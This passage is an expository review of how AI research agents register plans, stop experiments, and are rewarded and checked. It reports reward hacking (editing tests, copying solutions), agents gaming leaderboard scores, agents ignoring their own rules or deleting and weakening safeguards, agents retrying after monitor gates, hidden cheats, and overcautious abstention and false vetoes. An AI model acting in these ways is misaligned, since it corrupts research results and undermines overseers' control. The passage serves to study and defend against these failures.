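The comparison with monitoring committees has two limits. A committee looks at early data mainly because patients could be dying from a bad treatment, while a computer experiment that runs too long may waste only processor time. If that time is cheap, it is simpler not to look at the scores until the end. A committee also protects the estimate from people who have seen early results, but it can't force a sponsor to keep paying, so it couldn't have kept CONVINCE open.

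### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, design and planned analysis before seeing the data. Medicine adopted it early. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries.

Vaccaro argues that experiments in which people study AI agents need it too, because trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies. She ran 2,430 versions of a simulation that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The versions differed in details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. A researcher could report strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, depending on which versions they selected. An agent running its own experiments can search through versions as cheaply.

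A registered plan records how many variants the agent will try, when it will stop and which score decides the outcome. A reader can then apply the right threshold and notice if a promised result is missing. According to Vaccaro, studies with such plans tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with the plans reducing bias, but careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

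Registration can help even if the agent hides its earlier attempts. Suppose it tries ten useless variants, registers the best and tests it once on new data. The chance of a false finding returns to 5%, because the variant's lucky result on the old data doesn't affect the new test. But new data don't correct for a narrow choice of conditions. If models show anchoring under only one of fifteen sets of instructions, an agent that registers that set will confirm a real effect and may present it as a general one. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose how many versions they tried during development.

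#### Records that nobody can rewrite

A plan is of little use if the agent can edit it afterwards. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes an agent that studies how simulated four-legged robots navigate. The agent records each prediction next to its outcome on a card that nobody can change, so it can't later falsely claim to have expected the result. The agent refuted one of its own hypotheses, but that doesn't show how it would have behaved without the cards.

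*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes registering a hash of each research proposal when the agent formulates it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny edit to the file changes the code. Anyone can use the hash to confirm that a proposal hasn't changed, and the laboratory doesn't have to publish its idea early.

Run records can preserve cancelled work. *LoopTitan* (2026), a project by researchers and agents on the design of language models, released 482 run records from 12 studies, including 31 for runs that failed or were killed. Readers can therefore count these runs, and code can reject a claim that omits any of them. In 11 of the studies, the team also registered predictions before seeing results.

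An experiment can be flawed even when its record is accurate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude ran preregistered studies under a researcher's direction and logged planned changes as numbered amendments. One study examined the wrong program 384 times. Every automatic check still passed, because the checks confirmed that the code was identical under all conditions, and every condition used the same wrong program.

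#### Ideas dropped before the record begins

The most serious gap in registration is that it doesn't cover ideas an agent drops beforehand. If an agent considers 50 ideas, drops 45 and registers five, the record of those five can be complete and accurate but still reflect the agent's prejudices. Registration limits what an agent can do with early data, but it doesn't stop the agent from dropping ideas it expects to fail. Rewarding agents for good designs rather than good results might make them more willing to propose such ideas, but it wouldn't reveal the ones they had already dropped.

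Automatic logs can fill part of the gap. If an agent can run code only through the laboratory's software, the software can record every run, including trials before registration. A person who tries something on a private computer is harder to monitor. But a log of runs omits ideas the agent rejected while it was still thinking. Hashing proposals has the same weakness, since the agent decides when an idea counts as a proposal.

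Even a complete record depends on what the agent was told at the start. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent choose its own research questions and reported every run, not just the best papers. In 13 earlier trial runs, the agent's candidate questions and chosen papers changed a lot when Fujimura reworded the short description of the research area. A laboratory could save the agent's instructions and its full list of candidate questions before the agent ranks them. That would preserve the 45 dropped ideas, but not any that the agent left off the list.

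## Which rewards make agents stop for good reasons

Logs can show which experiments an agent dropped, but whether it has a reason to drop the right ones depends partly on its rewards. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Agents also respond to scores they see while working, such as their place on a leaderboard.

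### What agents learn from simple rewards

If an agent is rewarded only for completing tasks, giving up earns it nothing, the same as failing, so it may as well keep trying or cheat. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, measured how often agents cheated before the system had defences. They read the project's version history in 4.6–20.5% of cases, edited the test files in 2.4–19.4%, and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. Rewarding only right answers also discourages models from admitting ignorance. *TruthRL* (2025) found that models trained this way almost entirely stopped declining to answer.

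Even a sentence about what counts as success can have this effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could report instead of cheating. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 30 still cheated. Among 68 agents who worked in teams without that sentence and had no teammates' work to copy, 4 cheated.

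If only positive results earn a reward, an agent gains by cancelling experiments that look likely to produce a null result. In the duplicates experiment, it would do best to stop and try something else as soon as the first two scores matched. It would also prefer a trivial question with a 60% chance of a positive result to an important one with a 20% chance.

If every stop earns a reward, an agent can collect far more reward per day by giving up on every experiment, because declaring one hopeless takes a minute and running it takes 20 hours.

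### How much a stop should earn

A simple model shows how large the reward for stopping would have to be.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Succeeds honestly | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 |
| Declares that it is stopping | r |
| Cheats without anyone noticing | 1 |
| Cheats and gets caught | −1 |

If the laboratory catches cheating with probability d, cheating is worth on average

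(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

At d = 0.2, cheating is worth 0.6, so an agent with an impossible task will do better by cheating unless r, the reward for stopping, is above 0.6. But an agent with a difficult but solvable task can collect the same reward. An honest attempt with probability p of success is worth p, so if r is above 0.6, even an honest agent will abandon every experiment with less than a 60% chance of success, including a lot of worthwhile research.

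At d = 0.45, cheating is worth only 0.1, so an r just above 0.1 is enough to deter it. An honest agent then gives up only when its chance of success is below about one in ten. An exit therefore works well only if the laboratory is also good at detecting cheating.

Detection rates vary a lot with the type of cheating. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), fixed rules caught 27 of 55 cheats on impossible programming tasks, a rate at which cheating would be worth about 0.02 in the payoff model. A language model caught all 55, but these were simple cheats in which the code treated one test input as a special case. Selective reporting is harder to catch. The checker that Luo and colleagues tested caught 32% of projects with selective reporting from the papers alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code. Cheating would be worth 0.36 at the first rate and −0.34 at the second.

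That checker also wrongly flagged 27% of the honest projects when it had the logs. If a false alarm carried the same penalty as a correct one, the average reward for an honest success would be only 0.46. Even with r at 0.1, an honest agent would then give up on any project with less than a 22% chance of success. A laboratory that punishes cheating heavily therefore needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate.

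The model also assumes that the agent must choose between stopping and trying. If it can try first and still collect r after failing, it has less reason to give up early. With r at 0.6 and an attempt that lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, trying first has a higher expected reward than stopping immediately whenever p is above 12.5%. Letting the agent try first helps more with quick tests than with experiments that take days.

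#### Rewarding only justified stops

Making r depend on whether the stop was justified works better. Suppose a checker judges this correctly 90% of the time, and the agent gets 0.7 for a stop the checker accepts and nothing for one it rejects. On an impossible task, stopping is worth 0.63 on average, slightly more than cheating at d = 0.2. On a task the agent should have attempted, stopping is worth only 0.07, so an honest agent will attempt any task with more than a 7% chance of success. If the checker were guessing, stopping would be worth the same in both cases, as it is under a flat reward.

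The checker has to judge the decision to stop by what the agent knew at the time. Otherwise, the agent learns to stop only when failure is certain, which it almost never is in research.

### Catching the cheats that matter most

The value of −1 for a caught cheat matters too. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems and arithmetic puzzles, using a check that took few resources but that the models had already learned to fool. A reliable check took too many resources to run on every answer. On the programming problems, they could run it on a third of the answers that passed the first check.

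The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and every passing answer in a group is a cheat. If the laboratory catches all the cheats and scores them 0, every answer scores the same and the model learns nothing from the group. If it scores them −1 instead, training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it had the laboratory not caught it.

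Li and colleagues' choice of which answers to check also affected how much models cheated. When they chose passing answers at random, models were still cheating in 46–56% of their programming answers at the end of training. When they started with the problems where the fewest answers had passed, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps, with roughly half as many checks. A rare passing answer scores further above its group's average, so training reinforces it more. In a group of 16 answers, training reinforces a cheat almost four times as strongly when it is the only passing answer as when it is one of eight.

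A laboratory with a limited budget could likewise check an agent's surprising successes first. The experiments used models with three to four billion parameters that were already cheating in about a quarter of their answers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to research agents.

Rejecting a cheat may not prevent more cheating if other agents can read it. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's record also cheated. The payoff model leaves out this influence because it treats each agent separately.

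### Training models to admit that they can't do something

Researchers have trained models to give up honestly, mostly on questions with known answers. The results show why a flat reward for stopping is risky. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say it didn't know.

| Reward during training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, only an instruction to decline when uncertain | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
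| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| 1 if correct, 0 if declined, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Reward for declining only when no sampled answer was correct | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The flat reward in the third row greatly reduced wrong answers, but the model also gave fewer correct answers than before training. Gao and colleagues call this an "abstention trap". Early in training, the model fails every attempt at many questions. Declining one of these questions always scores above the average for that group of attempts, so the model learns to decline before it learns to answer. In one configuration, it ended up declining every question. It couldn't recover because when all the attempts in a group are the same, training has no better attempt to reinforce.

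Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model answer each question several times. The reward for declining was −1 if at least one answer was correct and +1 if none was. For the first part of training, they also rewarded only correct answers on half the data. The final model gave more correct answers and made far fewer mistakes than before training, but the share of questions it answered correctly was still 13.6 percentage points lower than for the model that never declined.

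This is close to rewarding only justified stops, but it requires a known answer and several attempts at each question. A laboratory could do this with small experiments whose results it already knows, but it would be impractical to repeat a 960-processor-hour experiment eight times to teach an agent when to stop.

#### Why models give up on everything

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same problem when they trained a small neural network to solve mazes. The network earned 1 for reaching the goal, c for retreating to a safe square that was easy to reach, and nothing if it hit a wall or ran out of time. With c at 0.1 it almost never retreated, and with c at 0.2 it soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or more, it learned to retreat every time, although every maze had a solution. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes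 a fixed reward for quitting as a setting that controls how often a model quits, but in the mazes that setting had a very narrow useful range.

According to the payoff model, a reward of 0.3 for stopping should only discourage attempts with less than a 30% chance of success. But an agent that is still learning may have less than a 30% chance on almost every attempt, so it gives up before it has improved.

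Arora and colleagues' solution is to train on the logarithm of the success rate, which gives rare successes more weight. An increase from 1% to 2% then counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious version gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for success. It solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems. It avoided wrong answers by giving up on at least 73% of the problems, which is reasonable only because the original model was usually wrong.

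Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how large the reward for saying "I don't know" could be before a model stopped trying to answer. A right answer was worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Their model got about 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered, so they predicted that it would keep answering as long as "I don't know" was worth less than 0.7. In two runs where "I don't know" was worth about 0.9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In one run at about 0.75, it kept answering. They think that training can improve a model's answers quickly enough that it keeps answering when the reward is slightly above the predicted limit. They confirmed this with a control experiment on a logic task, but not on the mathematics problems.

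Even at 0.9, the model should have kept answering problems it was almost certain to get right, so giving up on nearly everything is worse than the payoff model predicts.

#### Rewarding flaw reports too generously

An agent can also learn to report flaws that don't exist. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, two models had to say whether a program was correct. A model earned a fixed reward, without any check, for calling the program correct, and a larger reward for calling it buggy, but only if it supplied an input on which the program failed.

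When a confirmed bug was worth about four times as much as the fixed reward, the two models became good at finding bugs but also called many correct programs buggy. They recognised 80% and 74% of the correct programs before this training and only 45% and 52% afterwards. They earned nothing for these false alarms, but the habit of looking for bugs had carried over to correct programs. When a confirmed bug was worth a little under three times the fixed reward, both models recognised correct programs about as often after training as before.

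Each model had only one run at each reward level. Still, the result is a reason to avoid giving a research agent a very large reward for proving that a design is flawed. The agent might start vetoing sound designs too, even if false vetoes earn it nothing.

### Getting agents to report their own violations

An agent that cheats can limit the damage by admitting it, because people then have a chance to throw out the result. In Ghosh's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention any of their 52 cheats while working. When Ghosh asked for a final report after each run, the models disclosed all 55 cheats in the study, including three by Haiku 5.5. Asking for a report takes almost no effort. However, these reports didn't affect the agents' rewards. If an agent lost its reward during training for admitting a cheat, it might learn not to admit cheating.

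In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to be more open when questioned. They trained it directly on 770 short conversations rather than rewarding it for admitting mistakes. In each conversation, the model gave a right or wrong answer to a factual question, then said honestly whether it had been right. They then gave the model simulated tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret.

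The original model denied having a hidden objective every time. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, and rarely claimed one when it had none. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But it pursued the hidden objectives about as successfully as before. A laboratory that trained a research agent this way might therefore get honest answers about dropped experiments without reducing how many the agent drops. The training also taught the model to give wrong answers deliberately, an undesirable side effect in a research agent.

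Clear instructions may do more to prevent cheating. On the same 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with the ordinary instructions, 8 times when Ghosh added that an AI reviewer would read the record, and once when he instead told it not to write special cases for the tests. With that last instruction, it did about as well as before on the solvable versions. ImpossibleBench showed that some wordings work much less well on other tasks, so a laboratory should test them on its own experiments.

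### Nine agents competing with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They were scored on a scale where 0 meant no improvement over the weak model and 1 meant doing as well as a strong model trained on the correct labels.

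Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. They sent their predictions to a scoring program outside their working environment, with no limit on the number of submissions.

The agents also found several ways to game the score:

- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
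- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels of the examples they were least sure about.
- On mathematics problems, they guessed that the most common answer was correct.
- On coding problems, they ran the code to find out whether it worked, without using either model's judgement.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Capping submissions worked only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

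The best of 100 equally good runs will look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, and the best of ten about 1.5. Cutting submissions from 100 to ten therefore leaves about 60% of the gain from luck. An agent can also find the labels of five examples with only six submissions, an initial one and five more.

Some of the progress was real. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents hadn't used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

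The agents could also stop for good reasons. In development runs, those without a fixed workflow tended to try an idea in a small test first and run full training only if the idea passed. Wen and colleagues contrast this with automatic searches that drop ideas only because they score badly. An agent can read the training logs, notice that a bad setting caused the failure and try again. These observations come from informal trials, but they suggest that a low score is more useful when the agent also investigates its cause.

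### When the score stopped mattering

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, let small teams of Claude agents work on research problems for about 16 hours at a time. The agents submitted their findings for scoring on hidden data and could see one another's positions on a leaderboard.

In one project, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive later training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately but kept working, independently devising harder tests and using them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to keep random further training from removing the behaviour. The researchers repeated the project with one agent fewer and got much the same result. They considered the project by far the most successful of their three case studies.

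In another project, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, which a language model scored. They soon worked out that the scores varied by chance, and resubmitted the same text hoping for a higher score. The post had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers told the agents to do better research, but the agents kept chasing a higher score. After a restart with a fresh memory, one agent returned to collecting data, but it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

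The researchers suggest that the agents in the first project did better because they couldn't raise their score any further and were free to pursue the project's purpose. That fits the evidence, but the projects also differed in other ways. A technical problem with clear tests may be easier to pursue honestly than a blog post arguing for a set conclusion. Separating these explanations would require running the same project with and without a score that could still rise.

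Agents that set their own tests also decide what counts as success. That worked in the first project, but another agent might choose an easier test and declare the research finished. People also began to struggle to follow what the agents were doing, because the agents' descriptions of their work grew more obscure.

### Approving the experiment before its result

Some scientific journals have changed what they reward by accepting studies before anyone knows the results. In a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes. Unlike preregistration alone, acceptance of the plan commits the journal to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers carry it out properly.

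In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The difference is large, but the registered report format may not have caused all of it. Researchers chose whether to use the format, and those who expected a null result had more reason to choose it. Many registered reports also repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted the original finding. To measure the format's own effect, journals would have to randomly assign similar studies to each format.

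The principle can still apply to research agents. A reviewer could approve the plan before the run, and the agent could earn the same reward whether it finished the experiment as agreed or stopped for a reason listed in the plan. It would then have nothing to gain by avoiding a null result. In the duplicates experiment, the plan might allow the agent to stop if a sample contained too few duplicates, but not because the first two scores matched.

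Registered reports often also include quality checks, such as showing that the method can detect a known effect. If the setup fails such a check, the agent has a good reason to stop and repair the setup. In the Personas evaluation, the agent dropped its main hypothesis after a weak test, and a check like this would have helped it.

Agents can adapt to this reward too. An agent that earns most of its reward when a reviewer approves a design may learn to write convincing proposals for safe, dull experiments, and it could submit a thousand in a day, which no human researcher could do. Because the reward ignores results, the agent also has no reason to choose ideas that are likely to work. A laboratory could address both problems by limiting the number of proposals and using past results to decide which research areas get more computing time. The agent's reward for running an approved experiment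 would still not depend on the outcome.

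## How checks on designs and cancellations work and fail

An agent rewarded when a reviewer approves its plan will learn good habits only if the reviewer can tell a good plan from a bad one. Two research systems from 2026 check designs before running them. In one, the agent screens its own ideas and another model criticises the best of them. In the other, fixed code must accept an idea before the agent can test it.

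### Checks that the agent applies to itself

Fujimura's agent runs on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and chooses its own research question within a broad area. In the five runs of the October 2026 evaluation, the area was new technology applied to problems in society. The agent had to write at least 15 questions per run and ask six things about each.

| What the agent asks | What it does if the question fails |
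|---|---|
| Does the study really need the new technology? | Revises or discards it |
| Has anyone already applied this technology, or an existing method, to the problem? | Revises or discards it |
| Does the main result follow from definitions, or from how the data came about? | Revises or discards it |
| Can public data confirm the judgements that an AI makes in the study? | Revises or discards it |
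| Can the agent use the technology or its published outputs? | Discards it |
| Would each possible answer change somebody's decision? | Discards it |

The agent sends its five best questions, without its scores, to a critic running gpt-6-astra, then decides which criticisms to accept. After the study, a reviewer running Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the analysis and asks for corrections.

Over the five runs, the agent wrote 77 questions and pursued five. Fujimura reports that most of the other 72 were dropped for reasons that the six checks cover, but doesn't say how many were dropped for each reason. Some needed technology that the agent couldn't use, or had no public data to check the answer against. Others could be answered from a definition alone, or were too close to published work. One high-scoring question was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped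 it because it couldn't get the software's model weights. A laboratory with access to them could still run that study, so the question is worth recording.

Nothing enforces these checks. One question, about combining weather forecasts, was supposed to depend on a newly possible technology. The agent wrote in its notes that somebody could have studied the mathematics before 2024, but it kept the question.

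The critic raised 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 of them fully or partly. The criticism never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the instructions forbade the agent to accept or reject a question based on the critic's ranking. The critic was more useful for repairing designs. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method against the same map, so any errors in the map would have affected both. After the criticism, the agent used farmers' declarations instead, whereas a veto would have ended the study.

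The critic saw only 25 of the 77 questions. The other 52 never got a second opinion.

The checks also missed flaws they were meant to catch. The reviewer found that much of the weather study's result followed from mathematical properties of the forecasts. In another study, the correction under test had little to correct, so its lack of effect was largely predictable. Two other AI models later wrote 20 reviews of the five finished papers. In 19 of them, they judged that a reader could have partly guessed the main result from how the agent had set up the study. Nobody has compared these reviews with human ones, but they suggest that an agent judges its own research questions leniently.

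### Checks that code applies

In *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a dataset and a subject, and submits its proposal as a form. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 in the main study. A program reads the form and a log of the agent's actions, then accepts the proposal or returns it with a reason. A second check follows the experiment, and a third compares the numbers in the resulting paper with the recorded results.

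Li and colleagues tested the system on 36 datasets, including earthquake recordings and chest X-rays. The checks before and after the experiment rejected 115 submissions, and only four runs passed both without a rejection.

| When | Reason for the rejection | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | The agent left a required field empty | 25 |
| Before the experiment | The agent claimed that nobody had studied the question | 2 |
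| Before the experiment | The agent listed fewer than five candidate ideas | 1 |
| After the experiment | An analysis without a significant result was still in the paper | 51 |
| After the experiment | The verdict or the key numbers were missing | 24 |
| After the experiment | The main finding was missing or in the wrong place, or a dropped analysis had the wrong name | 9 |
| After the experiment | A reported number didn't appear in any program's output | 1 |
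| After the experiment | The agent hadn't looked at the raw data | 1 |
| After the experiment | The number of statistical tests was missing or too low | 1 |

In 25 of the 28 rejections before the experiment, the agent had left part of the form blank, and none of the 28 concerned the merits of a design. The agent also had to list at least five ideas in each run and choose one, so it dropped at least 144 ideas across the study. The code counted those ideas but couldn't assess whether the agent had dropped the right ones.

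By Li and colleagues' own counts, 60 of the 115 rejections, or 52%, concerned the selective use of results, though they write that two thirds did. Two thirds is about right only for the check after the experiment, where it was 60 of 87. Selective use was still the most common problem by far. In 26 of the 36 runs, the agent tried to present a non-significant result as a finding.

The system also didn't always enforce its checks. In one run, it wrote a paper even though the experiment never passed its check, and Li and colleagues include that paper among their 36 completed ones.

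#### A check that hides null results

The agent had to remove the weak analysis from the paper and leave it in the log to get past the most common rejection. It did this with 67 analyses, a fifth of those it ran. Its instructions apply the same rule to a failed test of the main hypothesis.

The rule stops the agent from presenting noise as a discovery. The agent must also count the hidden analyses when it corrects for the number of tests, so it can't make a result look stronger by removing the failures. But someone who reads only the paper won't learn what those 67 analyses found, so the code enforces a form of selective reporting. A better rule would keep one line in the paper for each analysis, marked inconclusive where the data don't support a conclusion.

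OmniScientist also sends the agent back to find a new question when an experiment gives a null result, up to twice per run. Of the 36 runs, 16 ended with a verdict of supported, 17 with mixed, two with refuted and one with no verdict. None ended with a null verdict. Li and colleagues don't count how many questions the agent dropped this way, so readers can't tell from the 36 papers how often the agent's first idea worked.

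### One design through the check

Suppose an agent submits the original version of the duplicates experiment to checks like OmniScientist's.

| What the check asks for | What the agent submits | What code can verify | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that would refute the hypothesis | "The models trained without duplicates score no higher" | The agent has stated one | Whether that result would really count against the hypothesis |
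| A large enough sample | "Three models per group, which is adequate" | The agent has given a number | Whether three models can reveal a difference that matters |
| Real data | A program that loads both texts | The program opened the files | Whether the texts suit the question |
| Real results | "Scores fell by 1.2 points" | The number appears in the program's output | Whether removing the duplicates caused the fall |

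The design passes on every point, even though the models trained without duplicates get less training and the fall could be due to that.

A short program could reliably catch this confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) by comparing the number of training steps in each group and rejecting the design if they differ. But somebody has to think of the confound first, and the next one will be different. For example, removing duplicates might also remove most of the text about the popular subjects that the quiz covers, and a check on training steps would not detect that.

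The sample size is easier to calculate but still needs judgement. If the scores of identical runs typically vary by half a point, the smallest difference that three runs per group will detect four times out of five is about 1.5 points. Detecting a half-point difference as often would take about 17 runs per group, or 5,440 processor-hours instead of 960. A program can do this arithmetic given how much identical runs vary, but whether detecting half a point is worth 5,440 processor-hours depends on how the laboratory plans to use the result.

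Code is best at checking that the agent has done the routine work and hasn't invented anything. A person or another model still has to read the design.

### Gates in customer service

A gate can also halt an agent mid-task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether gates stop customer-service agents from making changes that company policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify. Two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, each handled 90 simulated airline and retail requests three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

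| Gates in use | What happens when the agent tries to change a record |
|---|---|
| None | The change goes through |
| Verification | A model checks the change and records any objection, but the change goes through |
| Verification and correction | The agent sees the objection and can revise twice, then its last version goes through |
| Verification, correction and safe termination | If the revisions still fail, the software blocks the change and ends the conversation |

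Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations. The gates didn't reduce this rate significantly. In retail, where forbidden changes were rare, the full set of gates may have done harm. With it, gpt-4.1 failed in 17 conversations where it had succeeded in the matching conversation without gates, and succeeded in four where it had failed. This difference could be chance, given how many comparisons I made.

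Im traced two of those failures to a limit on the verifier's input. To save space, the software gave it only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one conversation, the status of the customer's order began at character 950. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation that the order was still pending, and the software then ended the conversation. Im didn't measure how many other failures had the same cause.

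This problem could easily occur in research, where designs and logs are much longer than customer-service messages. An agent might fix the duplicates experiment by giving every model the same number of training steps. If that change is missing from the text the verifier receives, the verifier will veto the design for a flaw the agent has already fixed. A laboratory should save exactly what the verifier read, so that people can distinguish this mistake from a sound objection.

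The gates' disappointing effect applies less well to research agents, because the models tested are old and a company's refund policy is far more definite than any rule about what makes a good experiment.

#### Stricter isn't the same as better

Im also asked several models to judge conversations after they had finished. Two people had labelled 120 of them and found 11 forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, passed six of the 11 when given only the conversation. Given the company's policy as well, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered entirely correct. A design checker with those error rates would veto nearly three quarters of sound experiments, and that loss would usually outweigh the benefit of stopping the flawed ones.

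A simple program also caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one, and it wrongly failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. Someone had to write down the expected answer for each task, and the program couldn't check whether a change had the right content.

Laboratories could use the same idea to catch runs that agents abandon without reporting it. If a registered plan lists six runs and the computing cluster's log lists only four, a program can flag the other two without analyzing the experiment.

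### Gates on the command line

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that type commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no real damage. A monitoring model scores the risk of each command. A stopping gate ends the task at the first command that scores above a set threshold. A retry gate refuses that command but lets the agent try something else.

Zhao and colleagues found that the stronger of their agents broke the sandbox's rules in about 34% of tasks when nothing was blocked. A strict retry gate, which intervened in 41% of tasks, reduced this to about 17%. They calculated from their logs that ending each task at the first blocked command would have reduced it to 10%. The difference comes from what agents did after a refusal. A research agent could likewise respond to a veto by submitting a slightly different version of the same bad experiment.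 But ending the task also prevents any good work that would have followed, just as a veto stops an experiment that the agent could have repaired.

When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its prompt, 181 of 400 tasks ended in an abort, more than they had predicted from agents that didn't know about it. When they kept the gate secret, the results matched the prediction. The number of aborts doesn't show whether agents had become more careful or had triggered the gate more often. A laboratory that tests a pre-run check without telling its agents can't assume that the check will work the same way once they know.

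The experiments used models from one family, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and the main experiments dealt with dangerous commands. A monitor can often recognise a command that deletes files from the command alone, but the flaw in the duplicates experiment appears only when someone compares the two groups.

### How a working check stops working

#### Rules that nothing carries out

In one of Fujimura's runs, the agent studied whether satellite data help match similar wetlands. Before seeing the results, it wrote a rule for qualifying its claim and planned to repeat the analysis with shuffled data as a control. The shuffled data helped about as much as the real data, but the draft's summary still claimed an improvement, without applying the rule. The reviewer noticed, and the final paper says the study did not establish any improvement from the satellite data.

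The agent had recorded a good rule at the right time, but the rule was never carried out. The agents in the shadow evaluations likewise acknowledged their rules about exploring ideas and later ignored them. Code could have applied this rule, since it mainly required comparing two numbers before accepting the summary.

A check can also run without affecting anything. With verification alone, Im's verifier could flag a problem with a change, but the change still went through. A laboratory can test for this by submitting a design that should fail the check and seeing whether the experiment starts.

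#### Safeguards that agents delete

Some agents improve by rewriting their own instructions, which may include the checks they have to follow. Usually a program compares the old and new instructions on a batch of tasks and keeps the new ones if the agent does better with them. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied how this process removes safeguards.

In one set of tests, the agent's notes contained other people's passwords, and four written safeguards were meant to stop it from using them. Two of these were each enough on their own. Deleting a safeguard caused new misuse in 1.6% of tasks when another still gave full protection, compared with 42% when the deletion left the agent unprotected. A batch of ordinary size would rarely reveal an effect as small as 1.6%.

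So and colleagues then proposed one deletion after another. When the program kept any version that solved more tasks, five of six trials ended without adequate protection, and four of those had no safeguards left. All six trials stayed protected when the program required a statistically significant improvement.

The stricter rule failed when safeguards slowed the agent down, because deleting them then produced a real improvement. In a second set of tests, which involved cleaning up files on a simulated service, one safeguard lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points. All six trials stayed protected when versions were compared on 20 tasks, but none did when they were compared on 40, because the larger test could detect the gain from deleting the safeguard. More testing made the outcome worse because the tests measured only success, not what would happen if the remaining safeguards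 failed.

In one trial, the program also checked directly for misuse in every task where misuse was possible, but it still accepted three deletions. The resulting instructions led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with a weaker one.

Most of these trials tested deletions that So and colleagues had chosen. When a model rewrote the instructions freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard but often weakened one. Of the ten accepted changes to safety text, seven relaxed a check.

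Research checks can overlap in the same way. Suppose a rule about training steps and a reviewing model each catch 90% of designs with unequal training, and their misses are independent. Together they let through 1% of these designs. If an agent deletes the rule to save time, 10% get through. If four designs in a batch of 40 have this flaw, the reviewing model still has about a two-in-three chance of catching all four, in which case the deletion would look harmless.

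A laboratory can prevent this by not letting agents edit the checks. It can also switch off one check at a time and see whether the others still catch planted flaws. Both approaches preserved the backup protection in the study by So and colleagues. The weaker model's 57.5% is also a reason to repeat the test whenever the laboratory changes the model its agents use.

#### Checkers with the same blind spots

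A second model adds little if it overlooks the same flaws as the first. Suppose an agent misses 30% of the flaws in its designs. If a checker also misses 30%, and its misses are independent of the agent's, only 9% of the flaws get past both. But if the checker misses 80% of the flaws that the agent missed, 24% get past both, compared with 30% without a checker.

Fujimura's agent and critic are both OpenAI models, so they may share some blind spots. The reviewer, a model from a different company, found serious problems of interpretation after the critic had finished. But the reviewer also had the results, which the critic didn't, so this doesn't show that using another company's model made the difference.

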